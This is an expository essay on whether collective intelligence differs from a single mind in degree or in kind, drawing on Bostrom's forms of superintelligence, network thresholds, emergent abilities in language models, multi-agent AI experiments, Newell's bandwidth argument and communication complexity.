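# Collective intelligence and single minds: a difference of scale or a difference of kind?

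## What is being compared, and the main positions

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, make decisions or produce knowledge. Firms, scientific fields and bee swarms all have it. A single brain also solves problems using many parts, none of which could do the work alone. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how similar groups and brains are. Some hold that they differ only in degree, such as in how quickly their parts exchange information, so a group with good enough connections would think as a single mind does. Others hold that a brain has something that no increase in speed or size would give a group.

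Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, observes in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* that SpaceX can design a better rocket than any individual engineer could. Suppose that a thousand engineers work on the design. Each has a brain of some 86 billion neurons, so the team has about 86 trillion. A single neuron contains no knowledge of rockets, but each engineer knows a good deal about some part of the design, such as engines or aerodynamics, and shares it through meetings, drawings and email. When one engineer looks at a temperature reading and remembers a faulty valve, she connects the two within a second. If she has the reading and a colleague remembers the valve, they can make the connection only if one of them thinks to mention what they know. Since the team has a thousand times as many neurons as she does, any advantage she has over it lies in how her neurons work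 together.

### Terms

Here, a *collective* is a system whose parts communicate through narrow channels, such as speech, text or signals, and could each solve problems alone. A *single mind* is a system whose parts share information so fully that people normally treat it as one thinker, as they do a human brain. The distinction depends on what the parts can do, however many there are. A computer that simulated one brain on a million processors would be a single mind, because the processors are not thinkers. These definitions leave open whether a collective could become a single mind if its channels widened.

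*Bandwidth* is how much information passes between the parts per second, and *latency* is how long one message, or one whole answer, takes to arrive. A system with high bandwidth can also have high latency, as Miles illustrates with two ways of sending a large file. A dial-up modem delivers the first bit almost at once but carries little per second. A disk in the post takes days but carries far more data. A one-terabyte disk that arrives after two days has carried about 46 million bits per second, roughly 800 times the rate of a 56-kilobit modem. Miles likens companies to the disk, since they get through a great deal of thinking but react slowly.

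Latency also limits how large a fast system can be. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second at most. For a signal to make a round trip between any two points in a brain within ten milliseconds, the points can be at most 0.6 metres apart. A sphere of that diameter has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres, the upper limit the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives for such a brain in *Superintelligence* (2014). Optical signals would allow a machine the size of a dwarf planet to meet the same deadline.

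*Integration* is how much the state of each part depends on the states of the others. It differs from bandwidth. A thousand televisions tuned to one broadcast receive a lot of data, but no set's state depends on any other's. Two rowers in a boat exchange hardly any words, yet each adjusts every stroke to the other.

Writers often call collectives "distributed", which can refer to location (the parts are far apart), control (no part directs the rest) or knowledge (no part holds all that the whole knows). A bank that keeps identical copies of its records in three cities under one management is distributed in location only. A bee swarm hanging from a branch is compact, but its knowledge is spread among the scouts and no bee gives orders. A brain is also compact, and its knowledge is spread over billions of cells. The word "distributed" alone therefore does not distinguish collectives from single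 minds.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Much of the recent discussion takes its terms from the third chapter of Bostrom's book. He uses "superintelligence" to mean intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains, and he distinguishes three forms of it.

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the original does. An emulation running at ten thousand times biological speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

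A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Because the definition refers to current systems, today's firms and states don't qualify, however capable they are. Bostrom grants that present-day humanity approaches superintelligence relative to Pleistocene humanity, whose population was at least a thousand times smaller. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, describes corporations as closest to the collective form in Bostrom's scheme. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because such work divides into pieces that one person can handle, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute.

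A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom concedes that the concept is murky, since nobody has experience of minds above the human range, so he looks instead at abilities that animals and some people lack. Some large animals, such as elephants and whales, probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies. But none of these animals has complex structured language, and their ability to plan far ahead is very limited. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune, although most of their other abilities are normal. Bostrom infers that some talents need particular circuitry as well as enough general processing, and that there may be talents for which no human has the circuitry.

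The collective form's place on the same list as the other two is doubtful. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares intelligence with baking. A baker can improve by baking faster, baking more or baking better cakes, and working in a group seems to be a way to achieve these improvements. On this view, a single mind of comparable speed could do anything a collective can, at least as well and with less communication overhead. A possible exception is that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, though the notes add that one fast mind could also vary its approach from hour to hour.

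Bostrom compares the three forms by their reach. A system's *direct reach* covers the problems it can solve as it stands. Its *indirect reach* also includes those it could solve after building better systems. Any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the others, so their indirect reaches are equal. Humans have the same indirect reach if they will one day be able to build any form of superintelligence. Direct reaches are harder to rank. Bostrom expects speed superintelligence to do best at tasks that need a long series of steps in order, and collective superintelligence to do best at tasks that split into parallel parts or call for many perspectives. He ranks quality superintelligence highest "in some vague sense". A comparison of groups with single minds has to concern direct reach, because indirect reach would credit a group with everything that any mind it could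 build can do.

Bostrom's remark about integration follows a thought experiment about MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. If a Newton or an Einstein arises once in every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive on MegaEarth at the same time, and Bostrom counts its civilisation as a loosely integrated collective superintelligence. He then supposes that its inhabitants find better ways to communicate and work together on hard problems. A collective that keeps becoming more integrated, he writes, "may eventually become a unified intellect", one large mind instead of a collection of small ones, and so could become a quality superintelligence.

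He offers no argument for this and no measure of integration, and he does not say whether the change would be gradual or sudden. In the previous chapter, he is sceptical of one obvious route, linking brains directly. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so a thought has to be translated into a shared code before another brain can use it, and language already provides one. He also believes that some problems may be beyond any loosely integrated collective, however large. This is consistent with the remark about MegaEarth, because on his account a single mind would come from connecting members more closely, not from adding more of them.

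### Four positions

One position is that groups and single minds are separated by a *difference of degree*, meaning a gap that closes once some quantity rises far enough. On this view, groups fall short of single minds because their members exchange too little information too slowly, or because they have too few members. Allen Newell, one of the founders of cognitive science, made an argument of this sort based on the low bandwidth between people. Some cognitive scientists go further and hold that all intelligence is collective, including a brain's. The theory of computation gives the view some support. Anyone with unlimited paper and time can carry out every step of any computation by hand, so in principle an ordinary person could solve any computable problem, and so could a crowd. Bostrom accepts this but thinks it settles little. He is interested in what a system can achieve with finite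 memory in a reasonable time, and a person who could learn to follow the steps of a computing machine might still never develop the theory of relativity.

Those who believe in a *difference of kind* expect a gap to remain however much these quantities increase, because they think something else is missing. AISafety.info takes this side, arguing that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to discover general relativity, since Einstein "was thinking on a qualitatively higher level". Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. Miles argues that a firm that combines specialists has broader intelligence than any one person, but not higher intelligence. All three compare a group of ordinary people with one exceptional mind. They do not claim that a brain outdoes a group merely by being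 one brain, and a defender of scale could accept their examples and answer that the physicists could add colleagues but not bandwidth. One participant in the discussion below *Superintelligence 5* objects instead that Einstein needed the earlier results of dozens of others, so the discovery was partly collective.

A position between these two is that scale produces a new kind of system past a *threshold*, a value at which behaviour changes abruptly. The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin called such changes metasystem transitions, and a standard example is the step from single cells to multicellular animals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel applies Turchin's idea to society. He describes human beings today as whole, autonomous systems and societies as much less organised and less able to steer themselves, but he expects a transition after which more and more memory, perception and action will take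 place at the level of society as a whole. Bostrom considers a related story in which the internet "wakes up". In the version he finds more plausible, many people improve the internet's software over many years, until one last missing constituent sets off a rapid rise to superintelligence. This version is a hybrid because it depends on a special constituent, whereas a pure threshold view requires only more of what is already there.

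Other writers attribute the gap to organisation rather than size or speed. The same people, with the same telephones and working hours, can form a clever institution or a stupid one, depending on who reports to whom and what happens to the reports. The post *The UFAI among us* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") treats corporations as artificial intelligences with human components, and rates their design as poor because they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly, and are even worse at adding up small correlations. Phil Goetz, in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, argues that science has a similar fault, because research activity grows with the number of researchers while a field's ability to recognise and spread good work does not. Others in the discussion preferred the simpler explanation that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. Bostrom also lists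 organisational faults, including status games and the concealment of information, and expects large gains from even partly fixing them. Growth alone would not close a gap of this sort, but the gap would not be permanent, because a group can adopt a better arrangement if somebody finds one.

### Capability, agency and experience

People who disagree about whether a group is really a mind often fail to separate three questions: what the group can do, whether it is one agent, and whether it has experience. Answering one does not settle the others.

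Capability means which problems a system solves, how well, and over how wide a range. Range matters because a pocket calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic but does little else. Capability is easily confused with agency, as an exchange about organisations shows. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, posted by sbenthall, counts organisations as intelligent partly because economists can model them as having preferences. It reports that Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on AI risk, disagreed because organisations are less versatile than human beings. Having preferences is a mark of an agent, whereas versatility is a capability, so sbenthall and Muehlhauser could both be right.

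A system is one agent if its choices fit together as the pursuit of one set of goals. Miles thinks corporations "pretty much" qualify, with the reservation that their stated goals differ from the ones they pursue. But one agent need not be one mind. Bostrom coined the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, a mailing-list message about the concept, explains that it "does not imply a unity of mind". A singleton could have one mind or contain a great many independent ones, such as those of human beings.

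A system has experience if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like for a person to taste coffee. Bostrom sets this question aside in a note and considers only what a unified intellect could do. Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, separates the issues in *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*. He regards it as uncontroversial that the world's connected computer chips form one very large machine. Calling that machine a superorganism suggests much more, perhaps a boundary that it defends, a sense of self or even conscious intelligence. Ability and experience need not go together, since a company might outperform every one of its employees without feeling anything, and a mouse very probably feels pain though it can do far less than a company.

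## How to tell a difference of degree from a difference of kind

The four positions make different predictions about what happens when a group gains members or better connections. One way to compare them is by a task's *exchange rate*, the number of ordinary members, at a given bandwidth, needed to match one better mind on that task. This is not an established term, and it is used here only to make the positions testable.

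### The exchange rate

Suppose an expert auditor checks 2,000 ledger entries an hour, and an ordinary clerk checks 100 just as accurately. Twenty clerks splitting the ledger finish when the auditor does, so the exchange rate is 20 for a ledger of any length. In general, let Q be the better mind's score on a task, and let G(n, B) be the score of a group of n ordinary members with bandwidth B between them. The exchange rate at bandwidth B is the smallest n for which G(n, B) is at least Q. If there is no such n, the rate is infinite.

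The clerks hardly need to talk, but on other tasks the rate depends heavily on communication. Suppose a problem requires ten insights. The better mind has them all, while an ordinary person has a one in ten chance of having each, independently of the rest. If people cannot talk, one of them must have all ten, and only one person in ten billion does. If they can tell each other everything, each insight need only occur to someone in the group, and 44 people have about a 90 per cent chance of covering all ten. An eleventh insight would multiply the number of people needed by ten if they cannot talk, but would add only about one person if they can. Much of the dispute is about whether people can pass on the insights that matter. Talking will not help if only someone who already has the other nine can understand the tenth.

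If groups and single minds differ in degree, the exchange rate should be finite on every task once the bandwidth is high enough. If they differ in kind, the rate should be infinite on some tasks at every bandwidth, or grow without limit as the tasks get harder. If the threshold view is right, the rate should drop abruptly at some bandwidth. If organisation is what matters, two groups with the same members and bandwidth could have very different rates.

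A fair test has to allow for speed. In a long serial task, each step needs the result of the one before. If a mind takes one second per step and a group's members take ten, no number of members can match the mind. The exchange rate is infinite, but the difference is still one of degree, because the gap would close if the members worked ten times as fast. Experiments can show that an exchange rate is finite by finding a large enough group, but they can't show that it is infinite, because a larger group might have succeeded. Anyone who claims a difference of kind therefore needs an argument for why extra members could not help.

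Experiments with AI agents come close to measuring such rates, though they usually compare groups with other groups. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) gave each agent twelve hours and compared a communicating team of ten with the best of ten agents working alone. The team did better on 8 of 12 tasks. On a task called Graph Node Classification, 100 agents in twenty teams of five did no better than independent agents, but 100 agents in two teams of 50 scored a perfect 100 both times. On another task, a single team of 100 fell to 27.5, although the smaller arrangements had scored within three points of each other. The value of an extra member depended on the task and on how the agents were grouped.

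Each extra member can also add less than the one before. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is named after the engineer Max Ringelmann, who found that people pull less hard on a rope together than alone. It studied teams of 2 to 30 language models that debated their answers. Individual agents corrected more mistakes than they introduced, but they also came to agree with each other, so a large team provided far fewer independent answers than it had members. If the number of independent answers stops growing before it reaches what a task requires, adding members will never be enough, even though every member benefits from the debate.

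### Performance against bandwidth

Another test is to raise the bandwidth between members while keeping the members and their total processing fixed, so that any improvement comes from the connections. If the group's score rises smoothly until it equals the single mind's, limited bandwidth caused the gap on that task. If the score levels off below the single mind's, bandwidth alone is not enough, although more processing or better organisation might still close the gap. A sudden jump to the single mind's score would support the threshold view.

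These curves are easy to confuse if the measurements stop too soon. For example, two hypothetical groups might score 100(1 − e^(−B/10)) and 60(1 − e^(−B/6)) at bandwidth B. At B = 1, they score 9.5 and 9.2, and hardly any experiment could tell them apart. At B = 30, the first group has reached 95, the same score as a single mind in this example, while the second has levelled off just below 60.

*TeamGym* (2026), a test environment for teams of AI agents, measures how far a team falls short of a single agent with the same information. The single agent first receives all the pivotal information for a decision. A team running on the same model then gets the same problem, but each member has only one piece of the information, so the members have to communicate. The drop in the success rate is the *communication gap*. Since the model is the same in both cases, a difference in model knowledge cannot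 explain the gap. But one comparison gives only one point on the curve, and a better communication channel might raise the team's success rate.

A flat curve can be misleading too. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), programming agents had a tool for messaging each other. Teams of stronger models sent more messages, up to 16.9 per task, but more messages did not bring higher rewards. Teams built from the two stronger models did about as well as they had without the tool, and teams built from the weakest lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that received each worker's results anyway. The agents may have had nothing useful to add, in which case we can learn little from the flat curve about whether sharing new information would help.

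### How more of the same can produce something new

It is not obvious how adding more of what a system already has could, past some threshold, change what the system does. In the classic essay on the subject, *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out how large systems behave. New properties appear at each level of complexity, so psychology is not just applied biology, and biology is not just applied chemistry.

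One of his examples is a series of molecules. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits above a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. It passes through the triangle to the other side about 30 billion times a second, inverting the molecule each time. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but twice the weight, and it inverts a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms keeps its left- or right-handed form permanently. The same laws govern all these molecules, but large ones have a lasting handedness that ammonia lacks.

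Anderson added that such changes become mathematically sharp only as the number of parts tends to infinity, and that real systems approach this limit without reaching it. He also allowed that there may be no useful parallel between physics and the far more complex systems of biology and culture. His essay therefore shows that adding parts can produce new properties, but gives no particular reason to expect that a large enough group will become a mind. Anderson ends with an exchange in which Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us and Hemingway replies that they have more money, and his point is that both can be right.

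Random networks are a mathematically simple example. Suppose that, among a very large number of people, each pair is linked by telephone with the same small probability, so that each person has c links on average. Let S be the share of people in the largest connected group. A person is outside this group only if none of their links leads into it. Each link leads into it with probability S, and the number of links varies randomly around c, so the chance that none does is e^(−cS). This equals 1 − S, the share of people outside the group. So S = 1 − e^(−cS), the equation that *Modelling Epidemics on Networks* (2011) derives in the same way.

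The equation always has the solution S = 0. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) uses a graph to show that a second solution appears only when c is greater than 1. The right-hand side starts with slope c and then bends downwards, so it can meet the straight line y = S again only if it starts out steeper than the line. The largest group contains a negligible share of the population when c is below 1, but its share is about 0.18 at c = 1.1, 0.58 at c = 1.5 and 0.80 at c = 2. *The structure and function of complex networks* gives a formula for the average size of a randomly chosen person's group below the threshold, 1/(1 − c), which is 2 people at c = 0.5 and 10 at c = 0.9.

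In a town of 1,000 people, 450 telephone links would leave nearly everyone in a small group, whereas 750 would connect more than half the town, so a rumour could reach most people. As links are added, the connected share rises from zero without a jump, though the curve bends sharply at the threshold. Crossing the threshold takes only more links of the same kind, so this is a difference of degree, even if the behaviour looks new. The same would be true of a group that suddenly matched a single mind at some bandwidth. However, the equation describes only how far a message could travel, and people who can all hear the same rumour are not necessarily thinking together.

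Groups that search for an answer can also have a threshold. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that test possible answers and report the results to d neighbours. The total number of tests per round is fixed. In each round, every surviving wrong answer branches into b more detailed ones. If each neighbour's report has a probability q of eliminating a given wrong answer, the number of wrong answers is multiplied by about b(1 − q)^d per round. In the full model, q changes as the search gets deeper, but a constant q is enough to show the principle.

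With b = 2 and q = 0.1, the number of wrong candidates grows by a factor of 1.06 each round with six neighbours, but shrinks by a factor of 0.96 with seven. After five rounds, the two groups would still differ by less than a factor of two. After a hundred, the group with six neighbours would have about 450 times as many wrong candidates as it started with, and the group with seven about 1 per cent as many. The change becomes sharper the longer the search goes on, much as Anderson's transitions become sharper with more particles. Zheng and colleagues expect a smooth crossover in any search of finite length.

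Some tasks have no such threshold. A wrong guess at a password reveals nothing about the other guesses, so reports only save agents from repeating each other's work. If each clue leads to the next, sharing results cannot shorten the chain. Communication helps most when ruling out one component eliminates every candidate that contains it, as when engineers look for a faulty combination of settings. On these tasks, teams of simple rule-based programs had thresholds close to the predicted ones. Language models fitted the theory less well, partly because they often did not report their results. On one task, the theory predicted a threshold of about 11 neighbours. Teams built on one of the models needed about 13 when every result was sent automatically, and about 29 when agents chose what to report. This fits the organisational view, since the same model with the same connections did much worse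 under different reporting rules. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives another threshold, for teams whose messages lose information in transit.

### Jumps that come from the measuring scale

A curve can also jump because of how researchers score the results. This possibility caused a long dispute about language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and traced the general idea to Anderson's essay. In one of their examples, three-digit addition and subtraction, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size.

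Another of their examples shows that a plateau can look like a difference of kind until models get larger. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given only one worked example, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the architectural changes they had proposed.

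Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the sudden jumps came mainly from harsh scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 17, 59 and 95 per cent, so steady progress on single digits looks like a sudden jump in whole answers. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump disappeared. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on the original measure. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for near misses.

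Researchers who study human groups could make the same mistake. Suppose a project succeeds only if ten handovers between colleagues all succeed. If better telephones raise the success rate of each handover from 80 to 95 per cent, the share of successful projects rises from 11 to 60 per cent. A researcher who counted only successful projects might report a threshold in bandwidth that would not appear in a count of successful handovers.

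Later work found that scoring does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured models' average error at predicting text and found that performance on two exams improved only once this error fell below a certain value. The turning point remained when performance was measured by the probability a model gave to the correct answer, which can change gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent for successively larger models would fall below the formula's cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump.

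Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that both sides were partly right. They trained small models hundreds of times on addition, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not, and the clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common score jumped when successes became the majority. Someone who trained one model of each size might see a jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck.

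In the same experiments, models with a single layer of processing never learned to add longer numbers at any width tested, whereas deeper models could. The single-layer models lacked depth, but depth is also a quantity. A plateau is therefore weak evidence of a difference of kind until researchers have varied each quantity separately.

A jump is more convincing when there is evidence of a mechanism behind it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Olsson and colleagues on 34 models. During training, every model with more than one layer suddenly got better at using earlier parts of a text, just as circuits called induction heads formed. These circuits find an earlier occurrence of a word and predict that what came after it will come next again. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump survives a change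 of metric, prompt or subset of the data, and whether a mechanism accounts for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of such jumps as contested.

### Does "kind" depend on the description?

One objection to the question is that two things differ in kind only under some description. Ice and water are different kinds of thing to a skater, but a thermometer might show a difference of only one degree. A firm and a brain are both networks that pass signals, but only the firm has shareholders. A similar objection applies to emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) imagines researchers who have only used large models. They would not know that small models lack some abilities, so they would have no reason to call those abilities emergent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) relates emergence to mechanisms such as coarse-graining, which replaces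 many details with a few broad variables, and choosing how much detail to leave out is part of choosing a description.

The exchange rate does not depend on these choices. Twenty clerks match the auditor whether we call them a team, a network or an organism. Stretching the scoring scale does not change the rate either. In the arithmetic example, a group and a mind with the same chance of getting each digit right also have the same chance of getting all five right. Switching between the two scores changes the shape of the curve, but not the point where the group catches up.

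The rate depends on the task, including any time limit, and on which results count as better. If a hundred amateurs need a week to match the accuracy of an expert's diagnosis, they can't replace her in an emergency.

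## Communication: how much the parts can tell each other, and how fast

Ten people who could share everything they knew might act as one very well-informed person. Allen Newell argued in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) that people communicate too slowly to do this, so no human group is a single rational agent. His is one of the clearest arguments that limited bandwidth alone is enough to separate groups from minds.

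### Newell's argument

Newell thought that scientists can describe the same system at several levels. The relevant ones here, from lowest to highest, are neurons, information processing and the *knowledge level*, at which an observer ignores the machinery and explains behaviour by what the system knows and wants. For example, we use the knowledge level to predict that a driver who knows the bridge is closed will take the tunnel. Newell presented the idea in *The Knowledge Level* (1980), the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Lieto, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Higher-level Knowledge, Rational and Social Levels Constraints of the Common Model*, quote the principle behind it, that an agent will use what it knows of its environment to achieve its goals.

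West and Shaeen (2022), in *From Neurons to Culture*, quote the question that Newell then asked about groups, which is whether an observer can treat one "as a single body of knowledge with a set of goals" and predict its behaviour on that basis. His answer has four steps:

1. A rational agent brings all its relevant knowledge to bear on its goals.
2. Each member of a group starts with only part of the group's knowledge, so the group can meet this condition only if its members share what they know.
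3. People exchange information far too slowly to share it all.
4. A group therefore does not act as one rational agent.

Suppose a nurse knows that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and a doctor in the same hospital prescribes it. Anyone who treated the hospital as one agent that knows about the allergy and wants the patient to recover would predict a different prescription. To predict what happens, we have to know which person knows which fact.

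One objection to the first step is that individuals don't use all their knowledge either. A man who knows that a shop closes on Mondays may still walk there on a Monday. Newell allowed for this by calling people "intendedly rational", and West and Shaeen describe his agents as doing their best with limited knowledge. If a person can forget the closing day and still count as one agent, one bad prescription should not disqualify a hospital. The argument then shows a difference of degree, since a hospital fails to connect what it knows more often than a person does, and faster communication would make such failures rarer.

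The second step is also doubtful, because members may need to share only a small part of what they know. West and Shaeen contrast Newell with the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on a naval ship in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Nobody on board knew everything needed to sail the ship. Near land, sailors on each side of the ship measured the bearings of landmarks through telescopic sights, another sailor wrote them down, and another drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. A bearing in whole degrees is one of 360 possibilities, or about 8.5 bits, so three bearings come to about 25 bits. The sailors measuring the bearings and the sailor plotting them did not need to know how to do each other's jobs.

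West and Shaeen take the ship as evidence that fairly large groups can overcome the bandwidth problem, but add that many groups probably still depend heavily on the thinking of individual members. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig rejects even this qualified claim. In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, he argues that when people solve a problem together, each contributing knowledge and skill, this gives us no reason to believe that the group itself has cognitive processes. Even if Ludwig is right, the ship's performance counts against Newell's claim about what groups can do.

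### Smith's way round the limit

The computer scientist John B. Smith made the most direct reply to Newell. In *Collective Intelligence in Computer-Based Collaboration* (1992), he admits that he cannot refute the premise about bandwidth and looks for a way around it. He restricts his claim to groups of 3 to 30 people who spend several weeks to several years producing something such as a report, a computer system or an aeroplane design. The groups must also collaborate, not merely cooperate. The teams mapping the human genome cooperated, because each could work on its own stretch of DNA and send its results to a central databank without following what the others did. A collaborating group has to produce a result that looks like the work of "a single good mind", with a clear purpose and no contradictions between its parts.

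The problem Smith addresses is that such products are often too large for any one person to know in full. In *Building a Concept of Collective Intelligence*, the second part of his book, he treats the people and their computers as one composite system. The computers hold the group's long-term memory, and members take material out, change it and put it back. Each member knows only part of the whole, but their knowledge overlaps, and Smith hopes that enough overlap will keep the whole consistent.

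A shared record reduces how much people have to read, although they read no faster. Picking out one page from a billion takes 30 bits, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. A member who knows what to look for can find that page without reading the other 999,999,999. But the record does not help an engineer who has a strange temperature reading and does not suspect that a colleague once dealt with a faulty valve.

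A group can save a lot of reading if each member's knowledge overlaps with only a few others'. Suppose ten people each write one chapter of a report. If everyone reads everything, they read 90 chapters in total, besides their own. If each reads only the chapters next to their own, they read 18. But a contradiction between two chapters will probably go unnoticed unless someone has read both, and reading only neighboring chapters covers just 17 of the 45 possible pairs. The group would have to put the chapters most likely to conflict close together, which requires some idea of where the conflicts will be.

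Smith's reply answers the claim that every member must know everything. It answers the worry behind that claim less well, because a group that shares only part of its knowledge can miss a connection that a single mind might have made. Smith also suspects that faster tools could change the character of a group's thinking, and that quantitative increases in particular functions "may produce qualitative differences" in intellectual behaviour. This is a form of the threshold view, though he does not say where the threshold would be.

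### How wide the gap is

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) measured how fast speech carries information in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency*. They recorded 170 people reading short texts in 17 languages. Some languages carry more information per syllable, but their speakers produce fewer syllables per second, and the average rate was about 39 bits per second. This figure is based on how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before. Including tone of voice and gesture would raise it, and accounting for the predictability of whole sentences would lower it.

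At 39 bits per second, an hour's meeting carries about 140,000 bits, or less than 18 kilobytes. Inviting more people does not increase the total if only one person speaks at a time. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits. Saying all of that aloud would take about 297 days without a break, and ten colleagues taking turns would need more than eight years. In Newell's table of time scales, a deliberate act takes about a tenth of a second, and the slowest social processes take about ten million seconds, or nearly four months. Sharing everything they know would take people far longer than anything in the table, so Newell was right that they cannot do it.

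Connections inside a brain carry much more information than speech does. The corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, has about 200 million fibres. If each carries one bit per second, the halves exchange 200 million bits per second, about five million times as much as speech. One bit per second is an assumed round figure. A busy neuron can send more, but many fibres are quiet most of the time and many carry similar signals. Even at a thousandth of a bit per second per fibre, the callosum would carry about 5,000 times as much as speech. People rely on this exchange for some tasks. After surgeons cut the callosum, patients often cannot name an object shown only to the right half of the brain.

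*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2025) estimates that human behaviour runs at only about 10 bits per second, which seems to point the other way. A fast typist, for example, makes about ten keystrokes per second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English text is so predictable. Games, memory contests and laboratory tasks give rates of the same order, although the senses take in around a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister infer that a brain implant would not let a person communicate much faster than a telephone does.

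On this estimate, speech is about as fast as anything else a person does, so the narrow channel between people may matter less than the comparison with the callosum suggests. But the 10 bits measure the brain's output, not how much its parts had to exchange to produce it. A judge's verdict of guilty or not guilty is one bit, but the judge needs to hear far more than one bit of evidence to reach it. The two halves of a brain may likewise need to exchange millions of bits to settle on the next keystroke.

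Zheng and Meister's estimate is a problem for anyone hoping to turn a group of people into a single mind by widening the channels between them. If people cannot deliberately put their thoughts into a message faster than about 10 to 40 bits per second, a faster cable's extra capacity would go unused. To be useful, the cable would have to carry signals from before the brain reduces them to one choice, but Bostrom objects that no two brains represent ideas in the same way. Some language models can exchange internal states directly, but they were built on a shared format.

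### Tasks with a minimum amount of communication

A clever group might still make up for a narrow channel by saying only what matters. The theory of *communication complexity*, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao founded in 1979, shows how much this can help. In the theory, two people each hold n bits of information and want to answer a question about both sets. There is no limit on their intelligence or thinking time, because the theory measures only the number of bits they exchange.

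Suppose two archivists each hold a copy of an n-bit document and want to know whether the copies are identical. To be certain, they must exchange about n bits in the worst case, as many as it takes to read the whole document aloud. To see why, suppose the document has three bits and they exchange only two. There are eight possible documents but only four possible conversations, so two different documents, X and Y, must lead to the same conversation when both archivists hold X and when both hold Y. If one archivist holds X and the other holds Y, each hears exactly what they would have heard with matching copies, so they wrongly conclude that the copies are identical. The same reasoning applies to documents of any length.

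If the archivists will accept a tiny risk of error, they can do far better. They agree on a random selection of positions in the document, and each counts the ones at those positions in their own copy. They tell each other whether the count is odd or even. Identical copies always give the same answer, but copies that differ anywhere give different answers half the time, because adding a differing position to the selection, or removing it, changes whether the answers match. After 30 such tests, each with a new random selection, the chance of missing a difference is less than one in a billion. One archivist can read out the 30 answers in under a second, however long the document is. If they don't already share a list of random selections, they need a few more seconds to agree on the tests.

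Randomness does not help as much with every question. Suppose two people each have a diary with n slots and want to know whether any slot is free in both. Mathematicians call this problem *set disjointness*. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved, in a paper published in 1992, that the two people must exchange a number of bits proportional to n, even if they use random tests and accept a small fixed risk of error. The diaries may have only one free slot in common, and a short summary of either diary gives little information about whether there is one.

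The slowness of speech hardly matters when two people compare ordinary diaries. A year has 8,760 hours, and reading out whether each one is free takes less than four minutes at 39 bits per second. Reading out a billion slots would take 297 days, whereas the two halves of a brain could exchange as many bits in five seconds at the rate assumed for the callosum. More people can help if the information is already suitably divided among them. A thousand pairs who each held matching sections of the two diaries could finish in about seven hours, but adding people who held none of the information would not speed this up.

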